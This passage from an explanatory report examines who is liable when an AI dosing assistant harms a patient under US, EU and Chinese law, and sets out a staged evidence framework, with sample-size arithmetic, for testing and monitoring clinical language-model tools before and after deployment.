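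The patient must also show that the overdose caused the bleeding, since some patients bleed on the correct dose. Suppose 2% of similar patients have a serious bleed on the correct dose and 6% on the double dose. Of every six who bleed on the double dose, two would have bled anyway, so the chance that the overdose caused this bleed is 4/6, or 67%. American courts usually require more than 50%, so she would prove causation. If the double dose raised the risk only from 2% to 3%, the chance would be 33% and her claim would fail, even though the physician made the same mistake.

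### What mock jurors and medical experts think

A physician can also harm a patient by ignoring good advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a physician consulted an AI system about the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard 900 milligrams or an unusual 4,500. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

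Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German laypeople and physicians. American juries decide whether a physician was negligent, but German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean less blame.

| Dose given and AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German laypeople | German physicians |
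|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against AI advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, against AI advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

Comparing rows with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, following the advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. In 2023, the gain among American adults was 0.42 points. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the smaller gain may not reflect a real change in attitudes, but hospitals should not rely on the larger figure.

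Physicians who received the unusual advice gained no clear protection by refusing it. American adults in 2023 rated giving the standard dose against advice at 5.03 and giving the high dose as advised at 5.16, a difference that chance could explain. Tacconelli and colleagues call acceptance and refusal equivalent for German physicians too, but this overstates their result. Their data are consistent with a preference of up to 0.67 points for acceptance, almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice.

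The physician in the invented case followed the AI's advice to give an unusually high dose, and participants in these experiments judged physicians who did this fairly leniently. A real court could be much harsher. The 2020 participants were told that the AI system had every regulatory approval, which a hospital's own assistant may lack. The high chemotherapy dose in the experiments was a personalised recommendation, while the enoxaparin dose in the invented case was a mistake. Participants didn't hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants in 2023, mostly for failing attention checks or not finishing.

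In a separate experiment, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025), 72.9% sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, compared with 50.0% when it had agreed. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 65.2%. The shares fell to 34.0% for the bleed and 56.4% for the cancer when jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it passes as clear that contain the abnormality.

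A hospital that measures its tool's error rate may therefore help its physicians defend themselves. How physicians use the tool can also matter. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes later research in which mock jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depended on how AI fitted into the radiologist's work.

A physician who thinks the AI is wrong may still face less liability risk by rejecting its advice. Tobia and colleagues note that this risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of losing in court if harm occurs. Suppose following the advice has a 10% chance of harming the patient, and a harmed patient would win in court 20% of the time. The physician's liability risk is then 2%. If rejecting the advice has a 2% chance of harm, and a harmed patient would win half the time, the risk is 1%.

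### The hospital

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, so a patient can sue it for an employed physician's mistake without proving that management did anything wrong. Many American physicians are independent contractors, which can defeat this claim, but the hospital may still be liable if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for it.

Hospitals also have duties of their own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a patient lost a leg after staff failed to act on signs that his cast was cutting off the blood supply. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital for its own failure to oversee his care. By the same reasoning, a hospital that gives physicians a dosing assistant should choose it carefully, test it and watch for errors.

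The claim against the hospital may be stronger than the one against the physician, who had no way of knowing that the software left out kidney results. The hospital could have found out by running the assistant on the records of a few past patients with kidney failure. If the hospital then relied on occasional staff ratings to reveal errors, the patient could argue that its monitoring was inadequate too.

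Test results can be used as evidence against the hospital. If they showed that the assistant got one dose in ten wrong for patients with kidney failure and the hospital launched it anyway, they would support the patient's case. But a hospital with no test results would struggle to show that it had been careful. If a hospital runs the model locally and has kept the exact version and a log of what the software sent to it, the hospital can repeat the request and show which part failed. It may be unable to do this with a proprietary service.

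### The integrator and the new European rules

Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes an injury, even if it was not negligent. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May.

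An assistant that a hospital was already using before the change stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. A substantial modification after the change would make it a new product. Turning a tool that summarises records into one that recommends doses might be such a modification, if this adds a risk the manufacturer had not foreseen.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several rules make it hard for the integrator to blame the physician:

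- The integrator's liability to the patient does not shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury.
- A warning such as "check every dose" cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes misuse due to a lack of concentration, which probably covers a tired physician who trusts a citation.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the integrator fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A court could therefore presume that the assistant was defective, without examining the model, if the integrator should have treated it as a medical device but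 did not.

Once the patient proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries. Bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner, so she might succeed even if the double dose raised her risk of bleeding only from 2% to 3%. The integrator could try to rebut the presumption with those figures.

The integrator might also argue that a wrong dose is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The argument is weaker for the assistant, because the directive lists AI systems as software and the error came from running the program.

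If the hospital had built the assistant itself, it could be liable as the manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and public funding does not exempt a hospital. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Veedfald* (2001), when a fluid made by a Danish public hospital service ruined a donated kidney. In *Dutrueux* (2011), where a heated mattress burned a patient during surgery, the court held that the old directive did not cover a hospital that merely used another company's product. A hospital that builds its own tool can therefore be liable without fault, in addition to its existing liability for negligence.

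### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

Patients will normally sue under the national laws that put the directive into effect, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, as of late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws, while twelve states had published drafts. Germany published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Patients generally can't use a directive directly against a private company, so a delay could leave them with the old rules.

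The laws also differ in places. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but Finland does not allow this defence. The defence would probably fail in the invented case anyway, since a simple test would have revealed that the kidney results were missing.

The new directive leaves negligence claims against physicians and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while a leading centre-right member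 argued that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

### The developer of the model

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, the German government's draft repeated this exclusion. The exclusion protects the developer but not a company that builds the software into a commercial product. That company is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code, even though it did not train the model.

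It is uncertain whether the exclusion covers a particular open-weight model. A university that publishes a model for research has a good case for being excluded. Companies such as Meta, Google and DeepSeek also release weights for free, but the directive covers free products supplied as part of a commercial activity. A company could argue that posting a model in a public repository is not commercial, and a patient could reply that the company does it to attract customers to its paid services. The patient could also argue that the model doesn't fit the directive's description of open-source software, which is that the source code is openly shared and anyone may use and modify it. Many developers keep their training code private, and some restrict how people may use the model.

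A developer the exclusion does not cover still has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains its model. In this case the integrator's software left out the kidney result, so the developer would probably not be liable. If the model had received the result and failed to account for it, the patient would have a stronger claim against the developer, especially if the developer had promoted the model for medical use. The developer of a general model could still argue that nobody should expect it to calculate doses safely without further testing.

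The developer may also be outside the EU. The directive lets patients sue the importer of a foreign product or component instead, but there may be no separate importer when a hospital downloads a model for its own use. A patient in Europe would usually find it easier to sue the integrator than a developer in Hangzhou or California.

### What a licence disclaimer can do

Licences for open-weight models commonly exclude warranties and the developer's liability, and some restrict clinical use. These terms are an agreement between the developer and whoever downloads the model. The patient never agreed to them, so they ordinarily cannot take away her right to sue. The European Union's Product Liability Directive also forbids any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

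A disclaimer matters more when the defendants divide the cost. Suppose a court awards the patient €1 million and finds both the integrator and the hospital liable. She can normally collect the full amount from either. If the integrator is a small company with €200,000 and no insurance, the hospital may have to pay the other €800,000, even if the integrator was mostly to blame. The hospital or the integrator might then try to recover money from the model's developer, and the disclaimer could defeat that claim. The directive expressly lets an integrator agree with a small software company not to seek repayment from it.

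If a model's licence prohibits using it to choose treatments without further validation and a hospital does so anyway, the patient can cite the licence as evidence of negligence. The restriction also helps the developer argue that it never intended the model to be used for dosing, though under EU law a court would still have to consider whether that use was foreseeable.

### The United States and China

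American product liability law varies by state, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. Courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, so a patient usually has to prove negligence even if the hospital built the tool. Makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. If courts extended this rule to AI tools, a notice telling physicians to check every dose would protect an American integrator much better than a European one. In some states, the notice would still not excuse a defective design.

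Chinese patients usually sue the hospital, because the Civil Code makes hospitals liable for their staff's negligence. If a defective medical device causes the injury, the patient can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that is not at fault can recover what it paid from the manufacturer. China usually does not classify a DeepSeek system that reads only text as a medical device, so patients harmed by its advice may be unable to use this rule and may have to prove fault.

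### Should the physician carry the risk?

Many physicians expect to take the blame. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist predicted that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system. Others wondered whether the hospital or the developer would be liable, and what would happen to a physician who disagreed with the AI and was wrong.

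Critics can argue that this arrangement punishes physicians for errors they cannot control. The physician in the invented case did not choose the model, write the software or decide which test results to send. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to prevent mistakes that careful people make. But a physician who was never liable for a bad prescription would have less reason to check kidney function, and only someone at the bedside may know that the patient fell that morning and hit her head.

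A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the error with the least effort. Suppose physicians send the assistant 20,000 dosing questions a year. Looking up the kidney result, at one minute per question, would take them 333 hours a year, and they would still sometimes forget. The integrator could make the software include the result every time, perhaps with a week's work. The integrator and the hospital that failed to test the integrator's product should therefore bear most of the cost of this injury. If the physician had ignored a fresh head injury that was not yet in the record, the physician would be mostly to blame.

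Making physicians responsible also works only if courts reward independent judgement, and the experiments with mock jurors give some reason to doubt that they do. The jurors blamed physicians less for the same dose when the AI had recommended it, and blamed radiologists more when the AI had disagreed with them. A physician who worries about lawsuits may conclude that agreeing with the model is safer than questioning it.

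## What evidence should come before deployment

A test on a few past patients could have revealed the missing kidney results in the invented enoxaparin case but could not have shown that the assistant was safe. To judge its safety, a hospital has to decide in advance what to test, how many cases to use and which results would make it stop.

The table sets out one possible sequence for a tool that recommends doses. The first three steps put no patient at risk.

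| Step | Question | Design | Main measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the intended use and tolerable error | What is the tool for, and how often may it be wrong? | Clinicians and pharmacists measure current errors and agree on a limit in writing | Dangerous doses per 1,000 decisions | They cannot agree on a limit |
| 2. Local test | Does this exact configuration work on the hospital's own records? | Clinicians compare its answers with their own for past patients | Dangerous answers, with an upper limit | The upper limit exceeds the tolerable rate |
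| 3. Silent running | Does it also work on live data? | The software stores its output and hides it from the treating clinicians | Missing data, delays, dangerous answers | Essential data fail to arrive, or errors exceed the limit |
| 4. Supervised pilot | Do clinicians catch its mistakes? | A few clinicians use it, and a pharmacist checks every dose | Planted errors caught, time spent checking | A dangerous dose reaches a patient, or clinicians miss too many planted errors |
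| 5. Concurrent comparison | Is care better with the tool? | Randomly chosen clinicians get it while others work without it | Prescribing errors, patients' health | An independent board finds more serious harm with the tool |
| 6. Monitoring and retesting | Is it still good enough? | Reviewers check random samples, and staff repeat the tests after every change | Dangerous answers per sample | Errors exceed a preset number |

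### Reporting checklists and standards of evidence

Researchers have written several checklists for reporting studies of medical AI. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale use by clinicians, CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop, fine-tune or test language models. These checklists list what researchers should disclose but don't set a minimum standard for results, so a trial report could satisfy every item in CONSORT-AI even if it showed that the model harmed patients.

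Few trial reports give enough detail for a hospital to reproduce what the researchers tested. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports against the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. Only 23% fully met the item on the model's version, and only 36.5% fully met the item on errors. None fully explained how the researchers handled poor or missing input.

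A report met an item only if it answered every question under it. The version item also covers whether the version changed during the trial, so some of the 77% of reports that did not meet it may still have named a version. But only 27% of the reports gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, and CONSORT-AI does not require it. Ko and colleagues want an extension for generative AI.

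Few standards define how much evidence is enough. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point to frameworks that rank evidence, from tests on past data, through silent running (where the tool's output doesn't affect care), to randomised comparison with usual care. These rankings don't determine which level a particular tool needs, and McKinney and colleagues note that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures. Regulatory authorisation doesn't guarantee sufficient evidence either. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA.

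*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) recommends listing the assumptions that connect a benchmark to real use, testing the doubtful ones, and deploying the model once it performs about as well in real use as on the benchmark. Listing assumptions is useful, but equal performance is not enough to justify deployment, because the model could be equally bad in both settings and the comparison does not show what physicians do with its answers.

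### How many errors are tolerable, and how many cases can show it

The tolerable error rate depends on how often physicians use the tool and how many of its mistakes they catch. Suppose they ask the tool for 20,000 doses a year and catch half of the dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, ten dangerous doses a year reach patients. To limit that to two, the rate must be no higher than one in 5,000.

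Whether ten dangerous doses a year is acceptable depends on how often physicians prescribe them now. Ten would be an improvement if the current number is 30 in 20,000 decisions, but worse if it is five. A hospital that does not know its current number has to measure it first.

A model that gives no dangerous answers in a test may still give them in practice. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the upper 95% limit on the rate. The rate is therefore probably below 1% if a test of 300 cases finds no dangerous answers, and probably below 0.1% if a test of 3,000 finds none.

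Showing an error rate below one in 5,000 would take 15,000 cases. If a clinician needs ten minutes per case, 300 cases take 50 hours, 3,000 take 500 hours and 15,000 take 2,500 hours. Few hospitals could spare 2,500 hours of clinician time. They could reduce the time needed by adding a fixed rule that blocks any dose above the maximum for the patient's kidney function, and then testing the model and the rule together. A program can check the rule itself on thousands of invented patients with almost no staff time.

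A small test also rejects many good tools. A tool that gives dangerous answers in 0.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. With 2,000 cases, the hospital could accept up to 12 dangerous answers and still be confident that the true rate was below 1%. The same tool would pass that test about 79% of the time.

If a model gives no dangerous answers in a test of 300 patient cases, its rate of dangerous answers is probably below about 1%. The limit is much weaker for small groups of patients. If only 30 of the 300 patients have kidney failure, finding no dangerous answers among them shows only that the rate for this group is probably below about 10%. The hospital should therefore add more of these patients and report their results separately. These limits also assume that reviewers notice every dangerous answer. If they notice only 80%, the 1% limit rises to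 1.25%.

### Testing the exact configuration

The configuration includes the model's weights, any quantisation, the system prompt, the randomness setting, the guideline library and the software that selects entries from the record. A test of the model alone would have missed the fault in the enoxaparin case.

McKinney and colleagues recommend testing on consecutive patients, so that unclear cases are included as well as textbook ones. The model should receive only information that was available at the time of the decision. A discharge letter that states the correct dose, for example, would give away the answer. The hospital should also run each case several times and compare results by age, sex and ethnicity. If a second model scores the answers, it should come from a different family than the model being tested, because models can give higher scores to output from their own family.

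Clinicians should write down their own answer before they see the model's, which the reviewer in the NHS medication study did not do.

Sivanathan and colleagues want testers to withhold some information and to weight errors by the harm they could do. They wrote this about unsupervised triage, but it also suits a dosing tool. The hospital could remove the kidney result from 100 records and count how often the tool reports that it is missing instead of recommending a dose.

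*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* presents the Lausanne researchers' test as a template for other hospitals. Ten patients were enough to reject six small models for decision support, but approving a model takes far more patients, because even ten answers without a dangerous error would be compatible with a rate of dangerous errors of up to 26%.

### Silent running

Past records are usually more complete than live ones, because live laboratory results may arrive late or a data connection may fail. Silent running exposes the tool to these problems without affecting anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS test of AI for chest X-rays in which staff used the hidden output to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

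Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of silent trials that found large differences in methods and no formal guidelines. Some trials measured things that were of no use to clinicians. A project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

Language models are harder to run silently than a tool that starts automatically when a physician orders a drug, because a chat window does nothing until someone types a question. The hospital can have the software send a standard question about each patient, but the questions that hurried physicians type will be less clear, and only a pilot can test the model on those.

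A hospital that makes 20,000 dosing decisions a year would collect 3,000 cases in about eight weeks. The physicians cannot see the model's output, so it cannot influence their decisions. Reviewers can therefore count how often only the model was right and how often only the physician was right, which are *w* and *r* in the earlier formula for the benefit of advice.

The hospital also needs a rule for when the hidden output reveals a real danger. A pharmacist outside the treating team could read the output every day and phone the ward if a patient is about to receive a potentially fatal dose. This would make the trial slightly less silent, but withholding such a warning to protect a study would be hard to defend.

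### Testing whether clinicians catch mistakes

Many hospitals rely on physicians to catch the model's mistakes, so they should test how well physicians do this as carefully as they test the model. The rate of dangerous advice that gets past physicians is the rate at which the model gives it multiplied by the share they miss. The junior anaesthetists in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment caught 22 of 80 planted errors, or 28%. At that rate, if two answers in 1,000 are dangerous, about 1.4 get past them. To reduce this to 0.5, physicians would have to catch 75%.

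During the pilot, the hospital can plant errors in practice cases that look like ordinary work, but never in a real patient's record. Some errors should come with a relevant-looking citation, because such citations led dermatologists to give up correct answers. Others should be omissions. If physicians catch 36 of 40 planted errors, the true share they catch could still be as low as 76%, so ten errors would be too few for a useful estimate.

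The hospital should also measure, on the same cases, how long physicians take to check the model's output. If a model saves six minutes on a discharge letter and a careful check takes five, the physician saves one minute. A physician who checks the letter in one minute appears to save five, but may miss most of the errors.

The override rate, the share of advice that physicians reject, is harder to interpret. If the model is wrong in ten of 100 cases and a physician overrides it ten times, the physician may have rejected all ten errors or ten correct answers. Independent reviewers have to judge a sample of the advice and physicians' responses to it, as the expert panel did in the Kenyan trial. If the override rate later falls, either the model has improved or physicians have become less careful. Repeating the test with planted errors every few months helps distinguish these explanations.

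Someone on every shift should be able to switch the tool off without approval. The hospital can test this by reporting an invented fault on a Sunday night and timing how long the tool takes to stop on every ward. Staff also have to be able to work without it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a pilot include explicit human approval, limited access rights and a tested fallback.

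In a larger study, people who did not build the tool should oversee its safety. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues had to report deaths and other serious events to an independent board within 48 hours. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial.

A hospital should set the highest error rate it will accept before it sees a pilot's results, as Stanford's experience shows. According to Shah and colleagues, Stanford's pilot of the ChatEHR chat began with 15 users and grew to about 150, and it found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. Executives saw these findings and approved the wider launch, but the paper describes no error rate that would have stopped them. The later average was 2.33, so the pilot predicted the error rate well, but without a limit set in advance, nobody can say whether the tool passed.

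### Comparing care with and without the tool

Comparing results from before and after a tool is introduced can be misleading, as the Haifa hospital's own figures may have been. A fair comparison therefore needs clinicians, preferably chosen at random, who work without the tool during the same period.

For an outcome that occurs in a share *p*₁ of patients without the tool and *p*₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

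*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial needs about 17,300 patients per group if the risk of a false positive is limited to 5% (z = 1.96) and the chance of detecting a real effect is 80% (z = 0.84). The Kenyan researchers planned their trial to detect a larger fall, from 2.0% to 1.0%, which needs only about 2,300 per group because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

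These figures assume that every patient provides independent information. In a cluster-randomised trial, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient of that clinician adds less information. The researchers have to multiply the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between clinicians. With 90 patients per clinician and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89. The 17,300 patients become about 32,700 per group, which would take some 363 clinicians in each. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians in total. Its researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006.

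Including fewer patients per clinician reduces the number of patients needed but increases the number of clinicians. With 30 patients per clinician, each group would need about 22,300 patients and 744 clinicians. Either version of the trial is far too large for one hospital.

It is more feasible to study outcomes that occur more often. Suppose 20% of prescriptions contain a dosing error, and the hospital hopes to reduce this to 16%. With the same design effect, it needs about 2,700 prescriptions and 30 clinicians per group. But prescribing habits may vary more between clinicians than patients' outcomes do. If ρ is 0.05, the hospital needs about 7,900 prescriptions and 87 clinicians per group.

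The Kenyan studies showed that fewer errors do not guarantee healthier patients. It makes sense for each hospital to measure errors itself and for a group of hospitals to study patients' health together.

### Monitoring and retesting

Shah and colleagues monitor whether the software runs properly, whether its output is still correct, and whether it changes care. Output can be correct without changing care. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a model can stay accurate after clinicians have stopped acting on its alerts.

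Stanford also periodically re-extracts some test patients' records and compares them with the saved versions. In the enoxaparin case, this check could reveal that kidney results had stopped reaching the model, even if the model had not changed.

Voluntary feedback is too sparse to replace these checks. About 5% of ChatEHR's users give any, and in Brussels the share of answers with a rating fell sharply after the pilot. Random samples work better if they are large enough.

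Suppose 1% of a tool's summaries contain a harmful error, a rate the hospital accepts. Reviewers check 200 summaries a month, expect two such errors and investigate if they find six or more. If the rate stays at 1%, they would still find six or more by chance about once in five years. If it rises to 3%, they have a 55% chance of noticing in the first month. If they check only 50 a month and investigate at three errors, their chance of noticing the same rise in the first month is 19%.

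After a change, the amount of retesting should depend on what has changed:

- For a new guideline in the library, staff rerun the saved cases it affects and a sample of the others.
- For a new system prompt, quantisation or record-selection program, they rerun all the saved cases.
- For a new model, they also repeat the silent running and the test with planted errors, because clinicians may not recognise the new model's typical mistakes.
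- For a new task or group of patients, they start again from the first step.

Saved test cases become less useful over time. If developers keep adjusting the prompt until the tool passes the same 300 cases, it may improve on those cases without improving on others. Reviewers should therefore add new cases every month and keep some hidden from the developers.

There is little practical experience to guide this step. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

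### Record search and treatment advice

A tool needs more evidence before deployment when its errors could do more harm or would be harder to notice, so not every tool needs the full set of evidence. The requirements below are examples.

| | Finding documents in a record | Recommending a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Local test | 300 questions with known answers | 3,000 cases, with extra patients at high risk |
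| Silent running | One or two weeks, to check data and speed | About eight weeks, or 3,000 live decisions |
| Pilot | Users open the source, and reviewers check a sample | A pharmacist checks every dose before the patient receives it |
| Concurrent comparison | Optional; time spent and documents missed | Required before general use; prescribing errors locally and patients' health across hospitals |
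| Monitoring | Monthly sample | Monthly sample, plus every dose that a pharmacist corrects |

Tasks that share a name, such as "record search", can carry very different risks. Failing to find last year's clinic letter causes little harm, because the physician notices that the letter is missing. If the search misses an allergy, the physician sees no sign of the error, which could be fatal. The hospital could test the allergy search as strictly as dosing advice, or have the software display the official allergy list without using the model.

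Summaries fall between the two, since a physician who knows the patient can catch errors that the next one cannot.

### What open weights make easier and harder

A hospital that uses an open-weight model can keep running the exact version it tested, so its test results stay valid, whereas a proprietary model can change under the same name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, recalls that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Those versions are now outdated, and some services let customers choose a dated version.

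If a hospital publishes its configuration, another hospital can also download the same weights and repeat the test with the same settings on its own patients. If the results differ, a difference in model version cannot be the reason. A group of hospitals can use the same frozen configuration in a joint trial, even if none of them is allowed to share patient data.

A hospital that runs its own model has no vendor watching for faults. If a particular drug name triggers a dangerous answer once in 50,000 requests, a hospital with 20,000 requests a year would encounter the fault about once every two and a half years and might take it for a chance error. A vendor serving 200 hospitals of that size would have about 80 cases a year and could warn all its customers. Hospitals with open-weight models could get some of this protection from a shared register of faults if they report their configurations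 in enough detail to show which ones match.

Even when a model's weights are fixed, medical guidelines change, and the server software needs security updates that can alter the model's output. Someone at the hospital has to follow these changes, pay for the retesting and decide when the model is too old to keep.

### Do models change faster than trials finish?

New models appear so often that a trial may describe one that nobody would still choose. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) call this version lag in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) go further in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, arguing that freezing a model for a trial is a poor fit for a technology that can learn from its users. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which the trial covers the whole system, including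 users and their screens, and the model may change while researchers monitor the results.

Testing a system while it changes makes sense for low-risk work such as drafting notes, and Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in some high-risk uses. But for treatment advice, the average result of a changing system may not describe any version that the hospital could use afterwards. Without a control group, researchers also cannot tell whether worse results in the fifth month are due to the model or the season.

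Trials can also be faster than critics suggest. The Kenyan trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks, and a journal published its results about 11 months later. A hospital group that analyses its own trial could act on the results long before publication.

Researchers could also use a platform trial to test new models as they are released, adding each one as a new group. A platform trial is one continuing study in which several treatments share a control group, and treatments can join or leave over time. Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Adaptive platform trials*, explain that separate two-group trials duplicate infrastructure and compete for the same patients. With 17,300 patients per group, testing three models in separate trials requires 103,800 patients, while testing them against one shared control group requires 69,200. The saving shrinks if the models enter at different times,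 because each needs controls from the same period.

Hospitals with open-weight models do not have to switch when a new one appears. Suppose the current model lets through ten dangerous doses a year and a new one would let through five. Delaying the switch by three months for retesting would then result in about one extra dangerous dose. Switching immediately could result in more than that if the new model has an unexpected fault.

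### Does testing cost lives where doctors are few?

Delay can do much more harm in a region with few doctors. Suppose a network of rural clinics treats 10,000 patients a month, and a tool would reduce treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%. Testing it for three months before launch would lead to 120 failures that the tool could have prevented. But if the tool would raise failures to 2.4%, launching it at once would cause 120 extra failures in the same three months, and without a control group the clinics might never notice.

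A phased rollout reduces this conflict. If a health service has enough staff to install the tool in only ten of its 40 clinics each month, most clinics have to wait anyway. Choosing the order at random adds no delay and lets researchers compare clinics that have the tool with those still waiting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. The clinics can also share one local test if they use the same configuration and treat similar patients.

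A tool may help most where doctors are least able to catch its mistakes, as in the earlier example of the village doctor and the specialist. A village may also have no pharmacist to check doses. The rural pilot would therefore need a pharmacist or physician to review the advice remotely before the patient takes the first dose.
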